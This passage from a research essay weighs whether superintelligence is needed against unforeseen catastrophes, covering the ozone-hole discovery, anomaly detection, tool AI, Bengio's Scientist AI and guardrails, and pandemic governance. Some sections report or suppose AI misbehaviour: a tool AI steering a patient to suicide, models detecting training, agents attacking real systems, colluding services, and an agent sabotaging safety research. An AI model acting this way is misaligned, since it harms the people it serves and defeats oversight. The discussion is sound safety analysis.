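Deutsch's views give little support to the claim that humanity needs superintelligence. He told Patel that people and AGIs can understand the same things, and differ only in speed and memory. He thinks people could keep up by adding computer hardware to their brains, though Patel doubted this would be easy. The astronomer Martin Rees, whose view Deutsch rejects, suspects that some ideas are as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Nobody could give an example of such an idea even if Rees were right, so the lack of examples is not evidence against his view.

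Deutsch's optimism is also more about what is possible than how soon it will happen. Horgan quotes his view that all evils are due to lack of knowledge in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*. Deutsch told Patel that a ten-kilometre asteroid heading for Earth would now just mean higher taxes. That may be true with decades of warning, but no existing method could stop a comet of that size with less than two years' notice.

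### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a more mathematical reason to expect narrow systems to fail. His *law of requisite variety*, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), applies to any system meant to keep conditions stable despite disturbances. In his example, a press photographer has 20 subjects that differ in brightness and distance. To make every negative equally sharp and well exposed, the photographer needs a camera with at least 20 settings.

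Ashby assumes that under any one response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome, so each response can produce the desired outcome for only one disturbance. With nine disturbances and three responses, at least six disturbances will lead to something else. In general, *D* possible disturbances and *R* possible responses lead to at least *D*/*R* different outcomes.

That assumption often fails, as Ashby recognised. If each response produces the same outcome for *k* disturbances, the minimum falls to *D*/*kR*. Protecting people from 20 viruses might take 20 vaccines, but one air filter could remove them all. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the similar example of a bacterium looking for food, which can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements yet copes with many different dangers.

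Ashby's law also doesn't require a single system to supply every response. A thousand narrow tools can offer as much variety as one general system, provided people can tell which one to use. They first have to notice that something is wrong, and the discovery of the ozone hole is a useful test of how well they do that.

### How scientists found the ozone hole

The ozone layer shields life from most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the 1970s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage it. They expected a global loss of about 1% per decade. But by 1984, the layer above Halley, a British research station in Antarctica, was about a third thinner in spring than it had been, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. Scientists had foreseen the cause of the loss but not its place, season or size.

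NASA had been measuring ozone from space throughout this period, but in the popular account its software threw away the evidence. *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a Lawrence Hall of Science text for students, says researchers told a computer to ignore readings outside the expected range.

Bhartia and McPeters (2018) dispute this in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. Both worked for NASA, and Bhartia presented the first satellite map of the hole. They explain that the software compared each measurement with 21 standard ozone profiles, which ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units, the usual measure of ozone. The software flagged readings far outside that range because it could not process them reliably. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017) gives the cut-off as 180 units in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*

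| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1983 | The satellite records very low ozone over Antarctica. Jonathan Shanklin, of the British Antarctic Survey, asks NASA whether satellites confirm low readings at Halley, but writes to a centre that does not manage the instruments |
| June 1984 | NASA processes the October data and finds a large number of flagged readings |
| Following months | The team rules out a faulty satellite, but the South Pole station's published readings are about twice as high |
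| October 1984 | New readings from the South Pole agree with the satellite |
| December 1984 | The team submits a summary of its results to a conference |
| May 1985 | Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Shanklin publish the Halley results in *Nature* |
| August 1985 | The NASA team shows its map at the conference, in Prague |

In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) recalls finding an earlier clue in the winter of 1978, when he plotted where NASA's software had failed to process ozone data from 1970–71. The failures clustered over Antarctica. Senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour and then left the matter unresolved.

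Everyone with direct knowledge agrees that NASA kept the flagged readings, but they disagree about whether anyone looked at them. Bhartia and McPeters say the data team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. Farman, in an oral history that a reader quotes below Gavin Schmidt's article, said that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data and that nobody was told. Bhartia and McPeters had a reputation to defend, and Farman was describing another group's work. The conference summary shows that the team had looked at the readings, because they submitted it five months before the British paper appeared. Farman thought NASA knew by about January 1985. How quickly the team first noticed is less certain, and Schmidt dates the processing to August 1984 instead of June.

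By the NASA scientists' dates, 22 months passed between the measurements and the Prague conference. NASA took eight of those months to get the data processed, because its computers were slow and it had no digital links to carry the data. The scientists waited another four months for a reliable ground measurement, because someone at the South Pole had read the wrong channels on the instrument. Halley's readings could have settled the matter, but they were not in the international archive. A more intelligent system might have flagged the South Pole readings as suspect sooner, but faster computers and shared data would have saved more time. Gavin Schmidt likewise blames poor communication more than excessive trust in algorithms.

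General intelligence mattered more for explaining the ozone hole. Farman's group blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others suggested rising air or the solar cycle. In 1986, Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that chemical reactions on polar clouds were responsible, and research flights over Antarctica produced the decisive evidence in 1987. A superintelligence might have thought of those reactions years earlier, perhaps before the hole formed. But people found the explanation in about two years, and the hazard developed slowly enough to allow that.

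### Detecting the unknown

The ozone flags were a crude form of *anomaly detection*, which looks for data that do not fit an expected pattern. Developers give the software examples of normal data, and the software scores each new reading by how poorly it fits them. The simplest method counts how many *standard deviations*, a measure of typical variation, a reading is from the average. A more elaborate method trains a neural network to compress and reconstruct normal data, then flags any reading the network reconstructs badly.

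Neither method needs an example of the hazard, so a narrow system can detect something its developers never imagined. This is the clearest exception to the claim that narrow systems protect only against what they were built for. But developers have to design for this deliberately, since the learned weather models trained without examples of strong cyclones gave no sign that their forecasts were wrong. A detector also monitors only what someone has chosen to measure, and it cannot explain what it finds.

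The drawback is false alarms. Suppose 1,000 sensors each take an hourly reading, and their normal variation follows a bell curve. The table shows the results when a real change shifts a reading by four standard deviations.

| Threshold for an alarm | False alarms | Chance of catching the change in one reading |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 65 a day | 84% |
| 5 standard deviations | 1 every ten weeks | 16% |

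Averaging four readings from each sensor halves the random variation. At the stricter threshold, the detector would then catch a lasting change of this size more than 99% of the time, with even fewer false alarms, after a four-hour delay. The Halley scientists similarly averaged their measurements over 11 days, which made the decline much clearer.

Averaging does not help if a sensor is broken, because the sensor may give the same wrong reading every hour. Investigators then need a second instrument, and the South Pole station shows that the second instrument can be the faulty one. General-purpose models can help sort the alarms, as SecureBio's do with genetic material from sewage, while people decide what to do next.

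### Are people too slow?

Humans have survived for a long time, which is evidence against frequent natural catastrophes, including kinds nobody has named. The low estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall therefore covers unforeseen natural hazards, so most of the unforeseen risk probably comes from new technology. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, likewise finds that extinction from natural causes is extremely unlikely but that the risks people create are much more uncertain.

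New technologies often give some warning, because people have to develop them first. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, an article in *Science*, about bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Human immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria. Few people had considered the danger, but the scientists thought that building the bacteria was at least a decade away, so governments and laboratories had time to prevent it. This is only one favourable case, and nobody can count the hazards that researchers have failed to notice.

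Faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of a response. Suppose a response would take people 24 months, six to work out what to do and 18 to build and test it. A system that thought 100 times faster would cut the six months to about two days, but the whole response would still take about 18 months. The time saved would prevent failure only if the deadline fell between 18 and 24 months. A superintelligence might also find a response that needed less building and testing, which could matter more than its speed. No one can estimate how often that would be possible for hazards nobody has identified.

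### Superintelligence as a source of new hazards

The same system could also create unforeseen hazards. If superintelligence compressed decades of invention into a few years, people would have less time to prepare for each new danger. Deutsch would probably reply that new knowledge also brings new defences. He told Patel that every harmless ball drawn from Bostrom's urn of inventions reduces the number of black balls, or catastrophic inventions, left in it.

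Some inventions do work this way. A better vaccine platform can make several future pathogens less dangerous. But the order of discovery matters, because a defence that arrives a year after the weapon may be too late. Deutsch partly accepts this. He calls the choice of what to discover first a scheduling problem, and when Patel asked about risky virus research, he agreed that pausing it until laboratories were safer could be reasonable in principle. But he was suspicious of stopping all such laboratories.

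A superintelligence would also be a new kind of hazard. To protect people from an unforeseen danger, it would need the freedom to invent responses that nobody had approved in advance. Its developers could test it on known emergencies, but not on the unforeseen ones it was built to handle. Requiring human approval for each action would reduce this risk but slow its response.

### Safeguards that do not depend on the hazard

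*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides protection into three layers: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and making humanity resilient enough to survive it. Prevention is hardest when nobody knows what to prevent, but resilience can still work. Suppose a disaster is not prevented, the response has a 50% chance of containing it, and resilience has a 90% chance of saving humanity if the response fails. The chance of extinction is then 5%. Raising the 90% to 95% would halve the chance of extinction, and nobody would have to identify the hazard to do so.

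Food reserves are useful in almost any disaster that interrupts farming or trade. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization puts world cereal stocks at roughly 30% of a year's use. They would last three to four months at normal rates, or nearly six if people ate all the grain instead of feeding some to animals. A year's supply for 8 billion people would be about 1.8 billion tonnes, which would cost around $450 billion at $250 a tonne, not counting storage. Because this much grain is about 60% of an annual harvest, governments would have to build the reserve slowly to avoid driving up prices for the poor.

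No affordable food reserve would last through several years of weak sunlight after a nuclear war or a huge eruption. *Resilient foods* are foods that people could still produce in such conditions. *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War* (Jehn and colleagues, 2024) estimates that seaweed farms could grow the equivalent of 45% of human food demand within 9 to 14 months, though much of it would go to animal feed and fuel. Reserves would have to feed people until then.

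Refuges could keep some people alive even if everything else failed. Finland's civil defence shelters have room for about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people, but they are meant for days or weeks, not years. *No Place to Hide?* reviews which regions could best withstand seven kinds of global catastrophe and finds none that is resilient to all of them. Australia does well against the widest range of these catastrophes, but would still need trade and international cooperation. Isolation and food self-sufficiency help in many scenarios, but measures that help against one disaster can make another worse.

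Protective equipment and spare factories cover a narrower range of hazards. At an assumed price of $40 each, reusable respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $2 billion. In 2023, the European Commission agreed to pay manufacturers up to €160 million a year to reserve capacity for 325 million vaccine doses a year. That is less than one dose per person in the EU, but the Commission can reserve the capacity before anyone knows which pathogen the vaccine must target.

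These measures depend far more on money and upkeep than on intelligence. They would do little against a physical change that made the whole planet uninhabitable, or against a hostile superintelligence that looked for the survivors.

### How fast, alien and irreversible a hazard must be

Superintelligence is necessary only if a hazard leaves people too little time to find a response but leaves a superintelligence enough time to find one and carry it out. If the danger kills everyone within an hour, even a perfect plan may be useless unless the system already controls the equipment it needs. If the danger develops over decades, as ozone loss did, people can misread an instrument, wait for the next year's data, and still respond in time.

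The hazard also has to be so unfamiliar that existing tools and broad safeguards, such as air filters, fail against it. It has to require an explanation that people could not reach in time, even with narrow AI searching the data and general-purpose models working under their direction. Needing a new explanation is not enough, because people regularly produce those.

Finally, the damage has to be permanent. If enough people survive with food, tools and knowledge, they can study what happened and prepare for the next time. So even a disaster that killed a billion people would not by itself show that only superintelligence could have prevented an existential catastrophe.

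Some hazards may meet all three conditions, but natural examples are hard to name. The clearest candidates are a hostile superintelligence and the weapons it might invent. The argument is therefore much stronger if someone has already built superintelligence.

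## General AI systems that are not agents

The need for new explanations is a reason to want general AI, but it isn't a reason to want AI that acts on its own. A general system could work out why the ozone layer was thinning and leave people to ban the gases responsible. Such a system might even be superhuman, so narrow tools and a superintelligent agent are not the only options.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

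Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the organisation now called MIRI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the software has no goal that deceiving anyone would serve. Karnofsky thought AGI could work the same way.

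In his account, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would best achieve an aim. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool gives a person a summary of the calculation, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can have the software stop after the calculation.

The early replies focused on the summary. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of asking an AI to prevent human suffering, which it could do by curing every disease or by killing everyone. A summary cannot list every consequence, and it might omit the one people would care about most.

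Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that a superhuman planner would be less simple than it sounds, because it could not examine every possible action and would have to search cleverly. Researchers needed about 30 years and new algorithms to solve any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves. A planner that outdid people on such problems would have to do original research too, so its inner workings might look much like an agent's.

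Yudkowsky also pointed out that people could not check many of the tool's answers. Rewarding it for explanations that leave users with accurate beliefs would give it a reason to influence those users. In an example from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to end a disease, and the AI replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction true and ends the disease at no cost.

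Answers are easier to check when people can test the result. The scientists in the Virtual Lab study, for example, could test the AI's nanobodies without trusting its reasoning, but nobody can test a plan to prevent a war in the same way.

### Comprehensive AI services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler thought researchers relied too heavily on the picture of superintelligence as a single mind with goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed *comprehensive AI services*, a collection of systems that each perform a bounded task and together cover nearly everything people want done. Each service has limited resources and stops when it delivers the result.

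Suppose a city wants a flood barrier. Several AI services could propose designs, others could estimate costs and look for faults, and people would choose among the designs. None of the services would need the goal of getting the barrier built.

The collection would be general even if every part of it were narrow, because one of its services would be to develop new services. This partly answers the objection that a narrow system protects only against the hazards its developers built it for. Once someone noticed a new hazard, the collection could produce a specialised tool for it if people described the task and there was enough time. Drexler also expected services to automate AI research, so the technology could improve quickly without any single system improving itself.

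### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a single general system without goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Their *Scientist AI* would keep the intelligence, limit its actions to answering questions, and have no goals:

1. Developers label the training data to separate facts from claims. "The vaccine is safe" becomes "this author wrote that the vaccine is safe".
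2. A *world model* proposes many theories of cause and effect that could explain the data.
3. It gives more weight to theories that fit the data well and are simple. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its initial weight, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.
4. An *inference machine*, which is a neural network, answers a question by estimating a probability averaged over the theories.
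5. The system keeps no memory of the exchange, so the same question always gets the same answer.

Averaging across theories matters when the evidence is unclear. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but the first predicts that a drug is harmless and the second predicts a 40% chance that it will damage the liver. The Scientist AI should report a 20% risk. An ordinary neural network might settle on the first theory and report no risk.

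Labelling claims addresses a different problem, which is that a language model learns to write what people would write, and that can include their lies and goals. The Scientist AI would instead have to explain why someone wrote a sentence, and its being true is only one possible reason.

A prediction can still influence events. A forecast of a bank run might cause one, while a reassuring forecast might prevent it, so either forecast could come true. A system free to pick either would in effect choose what happened. Bengio and colleagues would avoid this by asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

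They also suggest using the general system to make narrow ones. It could generate artificial examples in one field, such as immunology, for developers to train a smaller model on. The smaller model would inherit some of the general system's ability to handle new cases but cover only the relevant science. This could help where rare events leave a narrow system too few examples. However, the smaller model would also inherit the general system's mistakes, and someone would first have to build the general system and keep it secure. Narrow AI might then be enough for its users, even though its developers needed general AI to make it.

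### LawZero's progress through 2026

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI (Booth, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*, 2025). Its main result so far is a mathematical safety argument. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose training a predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of data. Its score would not depend on what happens after people act on its answers, so training would not directly reward it for manipulating anyone.

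They argue that to cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and that very few possible predictors would do this by accident. Their main theorem is

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*,

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. These numbers are only an illustration. The researchers give reasons to expect *C* and *R* to be small, but the theorem does not show how small they would be in a real system.

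The argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or the effects of several predictors interacting. It also sets out what the labelling step must achieve but provides no finished method for it, which is a large gap because the rest of the design depends on that step.

LawZero has also run experiments on existing language models. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models answered correctly, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these types of disturbance during training, so a model might learn to tell when it is being trained. This is a warning about ordinary models, but the experiments do not test the Scientist AI design. LawZero does not appear to have released a full version of Scientist AI.

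LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the organization's current research includes agents built on top of the predictor. So even the leading advocates of non-agentic AI see a need for systems that act.

### Gwern's case for agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs will lose to agent AIs even if both are possible. His simplest reason is speed. If human approval takes half the time needed for a task, making everything else instant only doubles the speed. The better the AI becomes, the more its users gain by removing the person. In chess contests that allowed computer help, human players at first chose most of the moves, later picked among the programs' suggestions, and eventually contributed little during play except mistakes.

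He also thinks agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a drug becomes toxic at some unknown dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams. A system given results for random doses would need roughly 1,000 of them to find the threshold to within about a milligram. A system that chose each dose could halve the remaining range every time and would need about ten. Similarly, AlphaGo became as good as a professional by studying human games, but superhuman by playing against itself.

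Gwern adds that an agent should do at least as well as a tool, because it can always decline to act. This holds only if the agent has learned when to decline, and the argument is about performance, not safety.

The argument about learning also supports only limited autonomy. A system can choose the next dose to test and leave the testing to a chemist, and AlphaGo played its extra games inside a computer. Neither system has to pursue goals in the outside world. The argument about speed is the more serious challenge to non-agentic AI, because a company that keeps people involved may lose business to a faster one that doesn't.

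### What companies deployed in 2025 and 2026

The market has mostly moved in the direction Gwern expected. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and Deep Research followed soon afterwards. Anthropic's Claude Code edits and runs programs. Some laboratories have begun to connect AI to automated equipment so that it can design an experiment, run it, and use the result to plan the next. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the UK research funding agency ARIA, describes this work as promising but at an early stage.

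However, companies kept people involved. Operator asked users to confirm important steps such as placing an order, and Claude Code asked permission by default before changing files, though users could turn this off. General models also proved useful in limited roles, as at SecureBio and in DARPA's competition. OpenAI paused some of its training after agents attacked real systems in 2026, so accidents can also slow the move towards autonomy.

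This record is better evidence for Gwern's prediction about what companies will build than for the claim that protection requires agents. A software company may lose customers if its product is slower than a rival's. A health agency doesn't face that competition, but it does have to keep up with the pathogen and any attacker who uses agents.

### How a loop turns a predictor into an agent

A short program could turn the Scientist AI into an agent, which it is designed not to be. The program would prompt it to predict what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the predicted action, add the result to the next prompt, and repeat. The Scientist AI would still store nothing between prompts, but each prompt would contain the earlier results.

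Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their 2025 paper. Their main technical answer is a guardrail, a second copy of the Scientist AI that estimates the chance of harm from each proposed action and blocks the action if that chance is above a set threshold. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the system it checked. It would also have to consider whole plans, because small risks add up. If an agent took 10,000 actions, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one causing serious harm would be about 63%.

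A thief could copy the predictor and run it without the guardrail, so Bengio and colleagues also call for security measures and laws. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding independent checks and operational controls. The design might prevent developers from creating an agent by accident, but someone could still create one on purpose.

### When services act as one agent

A collection of services could also behave like an agent even if none of its parts did. Suppose one service makes plans, another buys equipment, and a third measures profit, while their owner keeps adjusting all three to earn more. The collection would then pursue profit much as a single agent would.

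Drexler thinks designers can make it hard for services to collude by training them separately, giving them different objectives, limiting what they can tell one another, and using some of them to look for faults in the others' work. This is reasonable, but it depends on the services staying separate. The Hugging Face incident shows that developers can be wrong about how isolated their systems are, but it is only weak evidence about bounded services because it involved general agents in a single test.

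### When people are too slow

Some defences must act before a person could approve them. A fault on a power line can damage equipment within a second, so engineers install circuit breakers that disconnect the line automatically. A breaker can act without approval because it can do only one thing, under conditions people set in advance. The DART spacecraft steered itself towards its asteroid on the same principle. A general system could help design such devices without controlling them.

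This approach fails against a threat that is both fast and inventive, because nobody can authorise every necessary response beforehand. The clearest example is a hostile superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues accept in the 2025 paper that defending against one may require a safe superintelligent agent. They would use a Scientist AI to study whether people can build such an agent safely, since an agent that did the research might sabotage it. This significant concession applies mainly to a danger created by AI, not to asteroids or pandemics.

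### An oracle in an outbreak

An *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions. Suppose sequencing finds fragments of an unknown virus in the wastewater of two cities, and health officials have access to a general, highly capable oracle. The table shows how the officials and the oracle might divide the work.

| Link in the defence chain | Questions for the oracle | Actions left to people |
|---|---|---|
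| Detect | How likely is it that the fragments come from one new virus? Which sample would settle the matter? | Collect and sequence the sample, warn other governments |
| Devise | Which part of the virus should a vaccine copy? Which design should a laboratory test first? | Make the vaccine and run the trials |
| Decide | How many deaths would each policy prevent, and how uncertain are the estimates? | Weigh lives against costs and freedoms, and choose |
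| Carry out | Which supplies will run short, and where? | Make and deliver the supplies, vaccinate people |

The oracle could also choose experiments. Suppose it initially assigns a 50% probability to the virus spreading mainly through the air and 50% to it spreading mainly by touch. Test A gives a positive result 90% of the time if the virus is airborne and 10% of the time if it is not. For test B, the figures are 60% and 40%. A positive result from test A would raise the probability of airborne spread to 90%, but one from test B would raise it only to 60%. The oracle would recommend test A, and a laboratory would carry it out.

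An agent could save time by ordering materials and booking equipment itself. If developing a vaccine involved 50 such steps in a row and a person took four hours to approve each one, the approvals would add about eight days. That is short compared with the 342 days Moderna's vaccine took, but it would matter in a fast-spreading outbreak. Officials could avoid most of the delay by approving routine orders in advance and individually reviewing only risky steps, such as growing the virus.

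Some of the oracle's answers would be dangerous even if it could not act. Vaccine designers and attackers would both want to know which mutations might let the virus escape a vaccine. The oracle's operator would have to control who could ask it questions.

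## Whether capability or governance is the limit

Even if an AI could answer every question correctly, governments would still have to decide and act, and some people think protection usually fails at that stage. In their view, efforts to reduce the risks humanity faces are held back much more by a lack of agreements, institutions and spending than by a lack of inventions. If they are right, more capable AI would strengthen the parts of our defences that are already strongest.

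Much of this view comes from Ord's account of existential security. He does not count a low, steady risk as security, because the risk adds up over time. *What is existential security*, a summary of that part of his book, quotes his example. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

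In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord compares protecting humanity from existential hazards to putting out the present fires and then installing alarms and sprinklers. An invention may end one danger, but he thinks people need institutions that take each new danger seriously from the start to keep the risk falling for centuries.

He also thinks they need far more money. Lacey's *NTI Seminar* reports him saying that humanity spends less on securing its long-term potential than on ice cream, and suggesting that it start with 1% of global GDP. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites his estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. One percent of world output is roughly 10,000 times that. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner think $100 million greatly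 understates the real effort, because it omits income lost to safety regulation and any measure aimed partly at smaller disasters.

Ord lists "capabilities" alongside institutions, wisdom and will, so the claim that governance is *the* limit is stronger than his.

### Multiplying the four links

A simple model shows why the weakest link matters so much. If protection requires all four links to hold, the chance of protection is the product of each link's chance of holding. The figures below are invented.

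| Case | Detect | Devise | Decide | Carry out | Chance of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Perfect design | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.135 |
| Perfect detection and design | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Twice the chance of a good decision | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Perfect design that also makes the response cheaper and easier | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.32 |

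In the third row, a superintelligence that detected and designed flawlessly would still leave an 85% chance of failure. Doubling the chance of a good decision reduces the chance of failure much more than perfecting detection and design does.

The last row shows how the model can mislead. The model treats the links as separate, but better technology can make agreement easier. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Chemical companies expected to sell substitutes, so they had less reason to resist. The model also leaves out effort, and doubling the chance that governments act may be much harder than perfecting a vaccine. Finally, it counts a half-finished response as a complete failure, although such a response might save many lives.

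### Smallpox and biological weapons

The smallpox vaccine is the usual example of an invention that governments took a long time to use fully. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, but the last natural case of smallpox occurred in 1977. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an eradication campaign in 1959 but gave it too little money and staff. A stronger campaign, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported during the Cold War, started in 1967 and eradicated the disease in about ten years, for roughly $300 million.

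However, governance failure explains only part of the 181-year gap. Early vaccine spoiled quickly in hot countries, and a freeze-dried version that could survive the heat became practical only in the 1950s. A forked needle introduced in the 1960s let each batch vaccinate about four times as many people. Governments could have acted perhaps only 15 years sooner, though that would have saved millions of lives.

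The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons. Nearly every country has joined, but the convention has no system for checking compliance. Its support unit has only about four staff, compared with about 500 at the organisation that enforces the equivalent treaty on chemical weapons. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people in a biological weapons programme.

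Governments spent years negotiating a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. US officials argued that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. The worry about cheats was reasonable, because a laboratory can grow a weapon from a tiny sample with the same equipment that vaccine makers use. The lack of inspectors is therefore partly a technical problem, and better ways to detect violations might make a deal easier to reach.

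Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must also cover AI-enabled threats and attacks on agriculture and materiel. But the convention's four staff could not run an inspection system even if a perfect test existed.

### The Pandemic Agreement in late 2026

A newer treaty is stuck for reasons that have little to do with technology. The World Health Assembly adopted the legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO, but left an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing for later. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and in return get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs.

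The agreement cannot enter into force without this annex, according to TARDE's *OMS alerta para urgência de tratado global sobre pandemias*. Negotiators have held nine rounds of talks since July 2025 without agreeing on it, and plan more for January, February and March 2027, news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* reports. Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the treaty, gives the original deadline as May 2026 in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*. The ninth round ended on 13 November, and countries now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*.

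Some open questions are technical. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September delegates were still discussing how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories and databases would take part. But the main dispute is about who gets what. In Mediafax's *Șeful OMS cere măsuri urgente după noile focare de virusuri mortale*, WHO's director-general recalls that Covid-19 vaccines arrived in record time, but many countries had to wait while others bought more than they needed.

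The African Group therefore wants countries or regions to keep control of their samples and data, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post*. Manufacturers seeking access would have to sign one contract with the country or a regional hub and another with WHO. Under the existing text, participating manufacturers are asked to offer WHO 20% of their production during a pandemic emergency and donate at least half of that, but the annex still has to define who counts as a participant.

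This case supports the governance view better than smallpox does, because a better vaccine design would not settle how countries divide the doses. A factory that could supply everyone within weeks might settle it by making doses much less scarce.

### When the invention is missing

The search for an HIV vaccine is the clearest case where capability, rather than governance, has been the limit. Scientists identified the virus in 1983, and the following year the US health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing within about two years. Funders have since spent hundreds of millions of dollars in a typical year and paid for several large trials, but no vaccine has worked well enough for regulators to approve it. The best result, from a trial in Thailand reported in 2009, was about 31% fewer infections.

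HIV mutates quickly, covers its vulnerable parts with sugars, and inserts itself into the patient's DNA. Almost nobody clears the infection naturally, so researchers have no successful immune response to copy. In the product model, the chance of devising a vaccine has been close to zero, so doubling a government's willingness to use one would achieve almost nothing. More capable AI could help considerably, though it might be a narrow system for designing proteins.

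Even so, other inventions have filled part of the gap. In a 2024 trial of lenacapavir, a drug injected twice a year, none of the 2,134 women who received it caught HIV. Who gets the drug now depends largely on its price and on health budgets. The limit can move from capability to governance as soon as an invention arrives, so it is misleading to ask which one limits protection in general.

### Whether growth buys safety

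Technology might also ease the governance limit indirectly, by making people rich enough to care more about safety. Aschenbrenner had made this argument by 2019 in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing it. Faster growth would then raise the risk at first but shorten the dangerous period.

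The 2024 version of "Existential Risk and Growth", by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, describes two ways that faster technological development could lower existential risk. One is by shortening the time spent exposed to it. If a stage of development carries a risk of 0.1% a year and takes 100 years, the total risk is about 10%. Completing the same stage in 50 years cuts the total to about 5%.

The other mechanism is policy. In their model, the yearly risk is

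δ = δ̄ *A*^α *x*^β,

where *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, and δ̄ is a constant. People sacrifice the rest for safety, for example by funding disease surveillance or banning a profitable but risky process. In the example that the economists simulate, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology then doubles the risk, but halving *x* cuts the risk to a quarter. A society that became twice as productive and spent all the gain on safety would consume as much as before and face half the risk.

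Richer people have more reason to make that trade, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. If doubling consumption more than halves the value of an extra unit, the best policy eventually reduces the risk towards zero. Yearly risk therefore rises and then falls, as some kinds of pollution have done in growing economies.

The simulation starts with a risk of 0.1% a year, which begins to fall after about 25 years. In the simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The economists chose some of the inputs for illustration, so the direction of the effect matters more than its size.

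The result depends on three assumptions:

- **Growth is balanced.** Protective technologies speed up along with dangerous ones. In one of the economists' own examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while the rest of technology accelerates, and the chance of survival falls to zero.
- **Policy is good.** Governments weigh safety against consumption sensibly, or will eventually do so. A severe and lasting failure could reverse the result.
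- **The risk comes from having technologies, not from developing them.** If developing technology twice as fast doubles the yearly risk, the total risk of crossing a given stretch stays the same, before any change in policy. If it quadruples the yearly risk, the total doubles.

The newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) finds that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high, because stagnation is not safe once any risky technology exists. But according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), there may be a limit beyond which faster growth creates more risk than it removes.

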